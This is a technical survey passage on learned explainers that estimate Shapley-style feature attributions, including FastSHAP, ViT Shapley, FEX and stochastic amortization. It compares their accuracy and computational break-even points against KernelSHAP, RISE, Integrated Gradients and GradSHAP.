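A single set of features gives a very noisy training signal. To reduce the noise, FastSHAP trains on several inputs at once, computes the error for all classes together and draws several sets for each input. It also pairs each set with its complement, so the features hidden in one are visible in the other. Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 sets per input for tabular data.

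### The surrogate model

To evaluate v(S), FastSHAP needs an output for an input with missing features. By default, it gets this from a second network, the surrogate, which is trained on randomly masked inputs to match the probabilities the original model gives for the complete inputs. An optimal surrogate outputs the original model's average prediction over all inputs that share the visible features.

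This is the original SHAP definition of an absent feature, and it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. FastSHAP can also work with other definitions, but the surrogate needs only one evaluation per set of features, while filling in the absent features with values drawn from other data takes more than one.

Neither network needs gradients from the original model, so FastSHAP works with black-box access if the user can see the class probabilities and has enough inputs for training. Two of the models in the original experiments were collections of decision trees. Integrated Gradients would not work on these because their outputs change only in jumps.

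### The correction that makes the scores add up

A network's raw scores generally don't add up to the change in output. FastSHAP can divide the discrepancy equally among the d features:

corrected φᵢ = φᵢ + (1/d) × [ v(all) − v(∅) − Σⱼ φⱼ ]

If the explainer gives the head 0.5 and the fleece 0.2, the total is 0.1 too low. The correction adds half of that to each score, giving 0.55 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases the straight-line distance between the full set of scores and the true Shapley values. Here the distance falls from 0.158 to 0.141. An individual score can still get worse. The head's true value is 0.45, so the correction moves its score further away.

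Applying the correction both during and after training worked best. On the census table, the average distance to the true values was 0.023 with this approach, 0.041 with the correction only after training, and 0.050 without it. Once the correction is applied, the completeness gap is always zero, however poor the explainer is, so it can't be used to detect errors.

### The test on tables

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with four sampling methods on tables of census, bankruptcy and news data, which have 12, 96 and 60 features. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged and treated the result as the true Shapley values. They then counted how many evaluations each sampling method needed to get as close to those values as one pass of the explainer:

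| Method | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sets | 250–1,000 |
| Random orders of features | 300–1,000 |
| Random orders in opposite pairs | 200–500 |

The best sampling method needed 200 to 500 evaluations, far fewer than KernelSHAP. On a fourth tabular dataset, of bank marketing data, the sampling methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations under each of three definitions of an absent feature.

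These figures leave out the evaluations used in training. They also measure the effort needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy, which is fixed once training ends, while a sampling method can continue to improve. For the census table, evaluating all 4,096 sets gives exact Shapley values and takes only two to three and a half times as many evaluations as KernelSHAP needed to match FastSHAP.

### The test on images

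The image test used ResNet-50 classifiers on two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small photographs, which the researchers enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. Imagenette has 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The explainer was another ResNet-50, with its final layers replaced so that it produced one score per class for each of 196 patches.

KernelSHAP took part in two versions, one that sets hidden patches to zero and one, KernelSHAP-S, that uses the same surrogate as FastSHAP. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and CXPlain is an earlier learned explainer that doesn't use them. The scores are averages over 1,000 images, and a good explanation has a low exclusion AUC and a high inclusion AUC:

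| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
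| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP beat Integrated Gradients on all four measures and had the lowest exclusion AUC on both datasets, although its lead over Grad-CAM on Imagenette was within the margin of error. It lost to KernelSHAP-S on inclusion AUC, by 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on Imagenette. Jethani and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 result surprising because the KernelSHAP-S maps were so noisy.

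The comparison is weak evidence of how good Integrated Gradients can be. Integrated Gradients ran at the default settings of a software library, tf-explain, and the test didn't vary the number of steps. It also explained the original classifier, while FastSHAP explained a surrogate trained on partly hidden images. The network that computed the AUCs was trained in almost the same way as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, switching KernelSHAP from the original classifier to the surrogate improved both scores, lowering its exclusion AUC from 0.64 to 0.54 and raising its inclusion AUC from 0.78 to 0.86. Some of FastSHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients may therefore come from the surrogate rather than the explainer.

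The image test did not include RISE or GradSHAP, which Pan and colleagues later compared with a learned explainer. It also left out the correction, so FastSHAP's image scores do not necessarily add up to the change in output.

### The break-even count

Training FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 146.49 minutes for Imagenette. Afterwards, it explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. The break-even count is the number of explanations after which the time saved equals the training time:

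break-even count = training time / (time per explanation with the other method − time per explanation with the explainer)

Against Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, FastSHAP saves 0.91 − 0.04 = 0.87 minutes per 1,000 images. Dividing 693.57 by 0.00087 gives about 800,000 images.

| Other method | CIFAR-10, minutes per 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, break-even | Imagenette, minutes per 1,000 images | Imagenette, break-even |
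|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 2 million | 0.30 | 560,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 800,000 | 0.92 | 166,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 453.69 | 1,500 | 1,089.50 | 134 |

Using FastSHAP instead of Integrated Gradients to explain every image in CIFAR-10 would save less than a tenth of the time spent training FastSHAP. Compared with KernelSHAP, FastSHAP makes up its training time after explaining a small fraction of the dataset. KernelSHAP's time on CIFAR-10 works out to 27 seconds per image, the same figure that Chuang and colleagues give for SHAP on a 32 × 32 image. If their figure comes from this experiment, it is the time for an image enlarged to 224 × 224.

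KernelSHAP-S also needs a trained surrogate, which took 362.03 minutes for CIFAR-10. FastSHAP's training time appears to include that step. If so, someone who already has the surrogate would need only another 331.54 minutes to train the explainer, and FastSHAP would take less total time than KernelSHAP-S after about 720 images.

The timings are from 2021 and a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Faster hardware shortens both training and explaining, so the break-even counts should change less than the times. The settings affect the counts more than the hardware does. If Integrated Gradients used ten times as many steps and took ten times as long, its break-even count on CIFAR-10 would fall to about 77,000. Each count applies only while the explained model stays the same, because a new version needs a new surrogate and a new explainer. The counts also don't measure which explanations are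 better.

### Vision transformers

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) used the same loss to train an explainer called ViT Shapley. Blocking attention to hidden patches lets a vision transformer ignore them, but its outputs become unreliable when many patches are missing. Covert and colleagues therefore first trained the classifier further on images with random patches hidden, and used this version as the surrogate. The explainer was another transformer that started from the same weights.

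The paper also has a guarantee that the 2021 work lacked. For an explainer with corrected scores, the average distance to the true Shapley values is at most

√[ 2H × (L − L*) ]

where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). In the sheep example, H is 1 and the two losses are 0.025 and 0.0225, so the limit is 0.071, which is also the actual distance. With a real classifier, L* is unknown, so the formula can't show how accurate a particular explainer is. It does justify choosing the explainer with the lowest loss on new images.

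This test included RISE with 2,000 masks and Integrated Gradients with 10 samples. One dataset was Imagenette and the other was MURA, a collection of X-rays of bones and joints:

| Method | Imagenette insertion | Imagenette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
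| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley was best on every measure, with its largest leads in deletion. On a third dataset, of cats and dogs, RISE matched it in insertion, scoring 0.946 to ViT Shapley's 0.945. Integrated Gradients did only slightly better than a random order in deletion on Imagenette, but it used ten samples, when 20 to 300 steps are usual. RISE also used fewer masks than in its original experiments.

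The gap was wider for classes other than the correct one. Covert and colleagues measured how well the scores of removed patches predict the resulting drop in a class's probability. On Imagenette, the correlation for the wrong classes was 0.67 for ViT Shapley and −0.68 for RISE. RISE's correlation is probably negative because its scores are averages instead of differences. They are all positive, so RISE always predicts a larger drop when more patches are removed, but the probability of a wrong class tends to rise as evidence for the correct one is removed.

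The explainer took 10 milliseconds per image on Imagenette, compared with 1.24 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 8.21 seconds for RISE. Training it took about 19 hours on two graphics processors. Including training, its total time breaks even with RISE at about 8,300 images and with Integrated Gradients at about 56,000. Both counts leave out the time to prepare the surrogate.

The break-even count for Integrated Gradients applies to explanations of all ten classes. Explaining only the predicted class should take about a tenth of the time, which would raise the count to roughly 600,000. RISE wouldn't get faster this way, because its queries cover all classes anyway. However, RISE processed its masks one at a time, and batching them would have made it faster and raised its break-even count too.

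### How close the explainer gets to the true values

Covert and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 Imagenette photographs, each divided into 196 patches. Standard KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of one explainer pass, and the version with paired sets needed roughly 40,000. In the 2021 tests on tabular data, KernelSHAP needed at most 2,000, so the explainer's advantage was much greater on the photographs. The 2021 image test also used 196 patches but ran KernelSHAP at library defaults, so its KernelSHAP maps were probably far from converged.

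Full convergence took 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations, or 30 minutes to 2 hours per image. At that speed, 40,000 evaluations take about four minutes, so the 19 hours of training save time overall after fewer than 300 images. The two methods are equally accurate at 40,000 evaluations, which makes this comparison fairer than the earlier ones.

The explainer's scores were approximate. Their correlation with the converged values was nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others. The converged values also did better in deletion (0.589 against 0.691) and slightly better in insertion (0.990 against 0.985). Chuang and colleagues had warned that a learned explainer may lose accuracy because it learns a general pattern instead of focusing on the individual input. These results support the warning, although KernelSHAP needed hundreds of thousands of evaluations per image to get more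 accurate values.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used the loss beyond image classifiers. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) applies it to training examples instead of features, to estimate how much each example contributed without repeatedly retraining the model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses a learned explainer to compare several definitions of an absent feature. Each definition has often come with its own estimation method, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the definition from estimation error. Using the same kind of explainer for every definition removes the difference in method, though each explainer still has its own errors.

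*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent test of how much computation explainers need. Its explainer is for neural operators, networks that predict physical quantities such as heat or water height across a region. It can handle grids with different numbers of points, which FastSHAP can't. The table gives the median correlation with reference Shapley values, computed from 300,000 evaluations per explanation. KernelSHAP used 1,024 evaluations for the two smaller grids and 2,048 for the largest, and Integrated Gradients used 50 steps.

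| Problem | Grid points | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow) | 64 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Burgers equation | 256 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Burgers equation | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.970 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.136 | 0.898 | 0.923 |

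KernelSHAP's accuracy fell sharply on the largest grid, where it had only two evaluations per grid point. Integrated Gradients was more accurate than the learned explainer, OperatorSHAP, on the Burgers equation and less accurate on shallow water. The two performed about equally well on most of the problems in the study, which Stiller and colleagues attribute to those problems being close to additive. Where Integrated Gradients matched OperatorSHAP's quality, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, so OperatorSHAP saved little time per explanation.

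Integrated Gradients failed when the output was a yes-or-no decision, because every gradient, and therefore every score, was zero. OperatorSHAP's correlations on the same problems were between 0.83 and 0.99. Researchers can't use gradients to explain such decisions, so the relevant alternative is a sampling method.

Stiller and colleagues compare methods by model evaluations rather than time. By their count, training a learned explainer saves evaluations overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the physical problem and the classical method it replaces. They add that few people outside industry will need that many explanations before the model changes. The likely users are companies that monitor a model continuously or supply an explanation with every prediction.

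*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports much more trouble with FastSHAP on language models. It compared its own explainer with a FastSHAP explainer built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The FastSHAP explainer and the model it explained both had to fit in the processor's memory, which left room for only one text at a time, with 32 sets of visible words. Training was unstable and took three days on an A100 processor.

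As long as training keeps drawing new sets, the exact Shapley values minimise the average error in FastSHAP's loss, and using fewer sets per step only makes each step noisier. The paper argues that training with 32 sets teaches the explainer to imitate KernelSHAP with 32 samples, which is unreliable, but this doesn't follow from the loss. The small batch is a more likely cause of the instability. ViT Shapley also used 32 sets per image, but with 64 images per batch, so each step averaged over 2,048 sets instead of 32. Other learned explainers avoid this loss by training on rough estimates of the attributions.

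*GRAIL* (2026), a method for time series, uses the loss to train a fast version of an explainer based on Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features. The fast version is about 1,000 times faster than the exact calculation, and a correction makes its scores add up exactly. But its explanations were less faithful to the model on synthetic data with a weak signal. The paper recommends the fast version for everyday use on real data and keeps the exact calculation as the reference.

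## FEX: all three methods against a learned explainer at 100 queries

Pan and colleagues compared RISE, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, each given 100 queries per image, with their own learned explainer, FEX (Fast Explanation). They presented the work in 2025 at IJCAI, an AI conference, and their March 2026 preprint has the same results tables. After training on 1.3 million images, FEX scored best on all five quality measures and took less than 3% of the time the other three methods took per image. But 100 queries is a reasonable number for Integrated Gradients and very few for RISE, which affects both the quality scores and the times.

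### How FEX defines a score

Like RISE, FEX learns from masked copies of an image and needs only black-box access. Its definition splits the classifier's output for each masked copy equally among the visible patches, then adds up each patch's shares over all possible masks:

φᵢ(x) = Σₘ mᵢ × f(x ⊙ m) / |m|

Here mᵢ is 1 if the mask m shows patch i and 0 if not, and |m| is the number of visible patches. Unlike RISE, FEX divides by |m|, which gives more weight to masks that show few patches. Pan and colleagues call the result the empirical attribution.

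An image of 196 patches has too many possible masks to sum over, and Pan and colleagues wanted to avoid sampling masks afresh for every image. They noticed that the formula can also be read as an average. If masks were drawn with probability proportional to f(x ⊙ m) / |m|, a patch's empirical attribution would be proportional to how often it was visible. FEX approximates this distribution with a network, the explainer, which gives each patch a keep-probability between 0 and 1 and treats the patches as independent. The keep-probabilities serve as the scores.

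### Training on rewards

One training step works as follows:

1. Take an image and the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability.
2. Run the explainer on the complete image to get a keep-probability for every patch.
3. Draw five masks at random from these probabilities.
4. Run the classifier on each masked image. The mask's reward is the class probability divided by the number of visible patches.
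5. Adjust the explainer so that masks with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

If the head, fleece and grass in the sheep photograph each have a keep-probability of 0.5, the average reward over all masks is about 0.24, counting the mask that hides everything as zero. A mask that shows only the head and fleece has a higher reward, 0.9/2 = 0.45, so the update raises the keep-probabilities of the head and fleece and lowers that of the grass. In practice, a second network trained alongside the explainer estimates the average reward for each image.

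This is a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. Step 5 differentiates only the probability of a mask with respect to the explainer's weights, so it needs no gradient from the classifier. The rewards are noisy, so a few lucky masks could change the explainer too much in one update. Pan and colleagues limit this with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that uses the ratio of a mask's probability after the update to its probability before. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. They also add a small bonus for keep-probabilities near 0.5, so that the explainer keeps sampling different masks.

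Training uses only the top class of each image, so these steps do little to make the explainer give different maps for different classes. To address this, another loss term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to tie the average of each class's log scores to the class's predicted probability. An average of logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean, so if the classifier gives "golden retriever" 0.6 and "Siamese cat" 0.3, the geometric mean of the retriever's scores should be twice that of the cat's. Pan and colleagues show a picture with these two top classes, for which an explainer trained without the term produced maps that did not distinguish them. Removing the term also made the top-class maps worse, raising the positive AUC from 0.322 to 0.390 and lowering the negative AUC from 0.730 to 0.662.

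Pan and colleagues describe FEX as one of the first methods to learn an explainer directly through reinforcement learning. At least one earlier method, *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (2021), learned a policy for searching an image for the evidence behind a black-box classifier's decision. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer on masked images without reinforcement learning. When it selects the top-ranked pixels, it allows a pixel to be partly removed, so that derivatives can pass from the classifier's output back to the explainer. Its training therefore needs the classifier's gradients, unlike FEX's.

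### The reward favours a single mask

Maximising the average reward is not the same as matching the distribution in the definition. An average of rewards can't exceed the reward of the best mask, and it reaches that value only if the explainer draws the best mask every time. If one mask is best, the ideal explainer for this objective gives every patch a keep-probability of exactly 1 or 0. In the sheep example, the best mask shows the head and the fleece:

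| Region | Share of draws in which it is visible, by FEX's definition | RISE score | Keep-probability with the highest average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Fleece | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.39 | 0.425 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues argue that the high-probability parts of the distribution dominate its average, so matching those parts is enough. The example doesn't support this, because the best mask has less than a quarter of the total probability.

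A trained explainer's scores usually stop short of the extremes, because it trains on each image once and the extra loss terms keep them moderate. The scores therefore depend partly on when training stopped and how strong those terms are. They still rank the patches usefully, but they don't measure how much each patch contributed. Training pushes a patch's score towards zero whether the patch counts against the class or has no effect.

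Dividing by the number of visible patches can also reward very small masks. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 with all 196 patches visible, the reward is 0.005. If the probability is 0.8 with 20 patches visible, the reward is 0.04, and if it is 0.05 with one patch visible, the reward is 0.05. The single-patch mask gets the highest reward even though the classifier no longer recognises the object.

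The first version of the paper, *Fast Explainability via Feasible Concept Sets Generator* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024), guarded against this with a loss that penalised any change in the classifier's output. Its explainer was trained to find the smallest set of patches that preserved the prediction. The later objective also leads towards a small set of patches, but without that penalty.

### The image test

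The model being explained is a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet. The FEX explainer has the same architecture plus extra output layers. Pan and colleagues trained one version of the explainer on all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and another on 50,000. They trained FastSHAP only on 50,000 images because training it on the full set would have taken too long. AttLRP, an older method than AttnLRP, passes relevance scores backwards through the transformer's attention layers.

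The two AUC columns come from 5,000 ImageNet validation images and the other three from the images with labelled outlines. Low is good for positive AUC and high is good for the rest:

| Method | Positive AUC | Negative AUC | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.659 |
| FEX, 50,000 images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.786 | 0.671 | 0.469 |
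| FastSHAP, 50,000 images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.767 | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.302 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 | 0.564 | 0.614 | 0.371 |
| GradSHAP | 0.460 | 0.707 | 0.781 | 0.689 | 0.496 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.679 | 0.731 | 0.446 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.652 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.579 | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.324 |

FEX leads Integrated Gradients by 0.106 in positive AUC, and GradSHAP and RISE by more. In negative AUC it leads RISE by only 0.007 and Integrated Gradients by 0.008. With 5,000 images, the standard error of each figure can be as high as 0.007. Testing all methods on the same images should make the differences more precise than that, but Pan and colleagues report no error margins, so the order of the top methods in negative AUC is uncertain. The reward may explain why FEX's lead is smaller there, since negative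 AUC depends on ranking the unimportant patches correctly and FEX's objective pushes all of those towards zero. FEX also trains on masked images much like those in the two AUC tests, which should help it in both.

A random ranking should have nearly equal positive and negative AUC, because it makes no difference whether masking starts from the top or the bottom. In the random row they are 0.635 and 0.579, a gap too large to be chance with 5,000 images and three runs. The two tests must have differed in some way the paper doesn't mention. Methods can still be compared within a column if they all went through the same procedure, but the two columns are not on the same scale.

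AttLRP is the strongest competitor in the table. It nearly equals the larger FEX in pixel accuracy and mIoU, and it has a better positive AUC than all three per-input methods. It needs access to the transformer's internals, but someone with that access can get most of FEX's quality without training an explainer.

### Training data and architecture

FEX's performance depends heavily on the amount of training data. The version trained on 50,000 images has a worse negative AUC than RISE, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, and lower mAP and mIoU than GradSHAP. Its positive AUC is still better than theirs.

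This version is also the fairer one to compare with FastSHAP, which had the same number of images. FastSHAP does better on negative AUC, mAP (by only 0.004) and mIoU, while FEX does better on positive AUC and pixel accuracy. But the explainers also differ in architecture. FastSHAP used a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs a map, and FEX used a transformer. Pan and colleagues also trained FEX with a U-Net, but on all 1.3 million images, so the table doesn't show which training method is better when the data and the architecture are the same.

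The FEX paper concludes from the U-Net test that the choice of network for the explainer matters little. The positive AUC was 0.335 with the U-Net and 0.322 with the transformer, and the negative AUC was 0.713 with the U-Net and 0.730 with the transformer. But RISE and Integrated Gradients both had a higher negative AUC than the U-Net version, so FEX had the highest negative AUC only with the transformer. A customer explaining a closed model may not know its architecture, and so couldn't be sure of choosing an explainer network that matches it.

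Integrated Gradients beat FastSHAP on both AUCs, the opposite of the FastSHAP paper's result on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One likely reason is that FastSHAP had fewer images per class to learn from here. Imagenette has about 1,300 photographs for each of its ten classes, while the 50,000 ImageNet images provided only about 50 for each of 1,000 classes. FastSHAP might have improved with more data as much as FEX did, so this result is weak evidence of how good it can get.

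The labelled images used for the segmentation scores also come from ImageNet, so some of them may have been among the 1.3 million on which FEX trained. Pan and colleagues do not mention checking for overlap. FEX wasn't trained on the outlines, but the jump in mAP from 0.671 to 0.894 may still overstate how well the larger FEX would do on new photographs.

### What one budget does to each method

Setting K to 100 for every per-input method looks even-handed, but the methods are not equally close to their final results after 100 queries.

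For Integrated Gradients, 100 steps is within the usual range of 20 to 300. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes another attribution method, ran Integrated Gradients from a black reference image with 100 and with 300 steps. The scores differed by at most 0.01 on six measures, with values from about 0.3 to 3.4. More steps would probably not have changed Pan and colleagues' result much either, although their classifier may need more steps than the one in that paper.

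GradSHAP's typical sampling error with 100 draws was 6% to 10% in the earlier two-feature example. That is enough to swap features with similar scores but not to hide large differences. GradSHAP reached a pixel accuracy of 0.781 and Integrated Gradients only 0.564, which is surprising because the two methods average the same kind of gradients. The choice of reference inputs could be responsible, but the paper doesn't list them.

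RISE had 100 masks in this comparison, versus 4,000 to 8,000 in its original experiments. By the earlier estimate from GeoXplain's weather maps, two RISE maps from 100 masks each would have a correlation of about 0.17 with each other and about 0.41 with the map from unlimited masks. With 4,000 masks, the correlation with the unlimited-mask map would be 0.94.

RISE's results in the table only partly fit this picture. Its segmentation scores are at or near random, although it located objects well in the pointing game when it used thousands of masks. But its negative AUC is the best of the three per-input methods, which is hard to explain if its map is mostly noise. Smooth masks may help the score, because even a noisy RISE map removes patches in connected areas and leaves other areas whole.

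The ranking of RISE and Integrated Gradients may depend on their budgets. In the ViT Shapley experiments, RISE used 2,000 masks and Integrated Gradients used 10 samples, and RISE clearly beat Integrated Gradients in deletion on Imagenette. In the FEX comparison, with 100 queries each, Integrated Gradients is ahead on positive AUC, the closest equivalent to deletion. The models and datasets also differ, so the budgets may not be the only reason for the reversal.

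A limit on computing time instead of queries would hardly have helped RISE, which could have processed only about 120 masks in the time Integrated Gradients took for its 100 steps. The comparison is therefore realistic for someone who has only a third of a second per image, and RISE in its standard form is a poor choice for finding the most important patches in that time. The comparison is much weaker evidence about RISE with the usual number of masks. Someone restricted to 100 queries could also adapt RISE. Innani and colleagues suggest coarser masks or stratified sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly over the possibilities. The correction for how often each pixel was visible would help too.

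The small budget also makes RISE run faster than it normally does. With 4,000 masks, it would take about 10.4 seconds per image instead of 0.26. A larger K would thus have reduced FEX's lead in quality but made its speed advantage greater.

Plotting quality against the number of queries for each method would answer most of these questions. No such test of all three methods and a learned explainer seems to exist, and neither does an independent replication of the FEX results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and RISE but no learned explainer. It found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Pan and colleagues tested a single image classifier, so their ranking of the three methods may not hold for others.

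### Time, memory and the break-even count

Pan and colleagues timed 1,000 explanations on one machine with an Nvidia A100 processor. They put the training time at about five hours for 1.3 million images on a single A100, which is 18,000 seconds. The last column applies the break-even formula from the previous section, and the last two rows assume that RISE's time grows in proportion to the number of masks:

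| Method | Seconds per 1,000 images | Memory (GB) | Images until FEX breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX | 7.0 | 2.0 | – |
| FastSHAP | 11.6 | 1.2 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 14.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 million |
| AttLRP | 106.8 | 2.0 | 180,000 |
| RISE, 100 masks | 260.2 | 15.9 | 71,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 311.9 | 24.5 | 59,000 |
| GradSHAP | 313.2 | 7.1 | 59,000 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 10,408 | – | 1,700 |
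| RISE, 8,000 masks | 20,816 | – | 900 |

Integrated Gradients would take about 4.3 hours to explain all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which is less time than it takes to train FEX. With its original number of masks, RISE would take longer than training and running FEX after one or two thousand images.

Counting queries gives a similar answer and doesn't depend on the hardware. Training with five masks for each of 1.3 million images takes at least 6.5 million queries. The same number of queries would be enough to explain 65,000 images at 100 queries each, or 1,625 at 4,000. This count matters to a customer who pays for each query to a closed model, because FEX needs no more queries after training.

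The five hours may be optimistic, because 6.5 million queries would take 4.7 hours at the speed of RISE's queries in the timing test, leaving little time to train the explainer itself. Larger batches could have made the queries faster, though. FEX's time per image could probably also be reduced, since its single pass took 7.0 milliseconds while RISE took only 2.6 milliseconds per masked image.

Training on 50,000 images should take about 12 minutes if the time is proportional to the number of images. FEX's total time, including training, would then match that of Integrated Gradients after explaining about 2,300 images and that of 100-mask RISE after 2,700. But this version of FEX has a lower negative AUC than either method, and the best scores in the quality table belong to a different explainer that takes longer to train.

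Pan and colleagues claim that FEX uses 70% less memory than GradSHAP, which needs 7.1 gigabytes. RISE and Integrated Gradients need even more. Memory is easier to save by other means, however, since smaller batches would reduce what the per-input methods need, although the explanations might take longer.

### Claims about the other methods

GradSHAP and Integrated Gradients both need K backward passes, and they took almost the same time in the timing test. The paper's overview of compute requirements, however, lists K passes for Integrated Gradients but a fixed number for GradSHAP, however many queries it makes. Batching doesn't justify this difference, because software can process either method's queries in one batch with a single backward command.

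FastSHAP's loss doesn't use precomputed SHAP attributions, so its explainer could in principle be more accurate than KernelSHAP with any limited number of samples. Pan and colleagues also write, contrary to this, that FastSHAP depends on such attributions as pseudo-labels to copy and can't exceed their quality. FastSHAP's users do have to accept Shapley values as the definition of a good attribution, and by default the method relies on a surrogate model. FEX needs no surrogate, but its users have to accept a definition too, and its training objective doesn't match that definition.

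Pan and colleagues left Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and FastSHAP out of the text experiment, arguing that these methods do not apply directly to discrete words. They used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then added words to an empty text in order of importance and tracked the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. FEX did better than RISE, Grad-CAM and AttLRP.

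But Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP can both work on word embeddings, as Integrated Gradients did in its original 2017 paper. Grad-CAM, which Pan and colleagues did include, also takes gradients with respect to values inside the network, not the words themselves. FastSHAP, like FEX, only has to hide words. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, the obstacle to training FastSHAP on text was memory, not the discreteness of words. The text experiment is therefore evidence that FEX works beyond images, but it doesn't show how FEX compares with Integrated Gradients or GradSHAP on text.

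## Hybrids: training on noisy estimates and returning to sampling when needed

One way to train an explainer is to compute attributions for many inputs with a per-input method and fit a network to them, as in ordinary supervised learning. This is more direct than FastSHAP or FEX, neither of which trains on finished attributions, but accurate attributions are slow to compute. In the ViT Shapley tests, KernelSHAP took 30 minutes to 2 hours per image to converge. At that speed, labelling Imagenette's 9,469 training images would take at least six months on one machine. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that rough attributions are enough, as long as their errors average out to zero.

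### Squared error with noisy labels

In the sheep example, the head's Shapley value is 0.45, but a single random order of adding the regions gives it either 0.3 or 0.6. A network trained on such labels never sees the right answer. If it outputs p for the head, its expected squared error is

½(p − 0.3)² + ½(p − 0.6)² = (p − 0.45)² + 0.0225

The last term is the variance of the labels. It doesn't depend on p, so the error is smallest at p = 0.45, the exact Shapley value. In general, for a network output â and a noisy label ã,

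E‖â − ã‖² = ‖â − E[ã]‖² + variance of ã

The best output is therefore the average label, E[ã]. If the labels are unbiased, this average is the true attribution.

Biased labels train the network toward the wrong answer. If the sampling put the head first in three orders out of four, the labels would average 0.375, and the network would approach that value however many labels it was trained on. Noise only slows training. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error that grows with the variance of the labels and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

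In their experiments, each image has only one label, so the network has to average across similar images. A large network could memorise the noise in each label. To prevent this, they keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on separate validation images. The validation labels are noisy too, but the noise raises every version's expected loss by the same amount, so it doesn't bias the choice.

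One of their tests shows how much bias in the labels matters. They trained explainers on labels from KernelSHAP, random orders and SGD-Shapley, which solves KernelSHAP's least-squares problem by gradient descent. SGD-Shapley's labels often had the lowest squared error, but they are biased, and the explainer trained on them was less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures. Random orders are unbiased, and KernelSHAP's bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. Explainers trained on labels from these two methods were more accurate than the labels.

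### Error at equal compute

The main experiment followed the ViT Shapley setup on Imagenette, with 196 patches per photograph. The reference values came from running KernelSHAP with a million evaluations on each of 100 images. An explainer trained on labels from 512 evaluations each had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 evaluations, roughly 40 times as many. Across the label budgets, the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 evaluations.

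The 40-fold figure excludes the computation for training the explainer. Each pass through the training data takes as much computation as 3.65 extra evaluations per image, so 50 passes take as much as about 183. Adding these to the 512 lowers the reduction to about 29-fold. This figure applies to explaining the training images, whereas a new image takes only one pass of the explainer.

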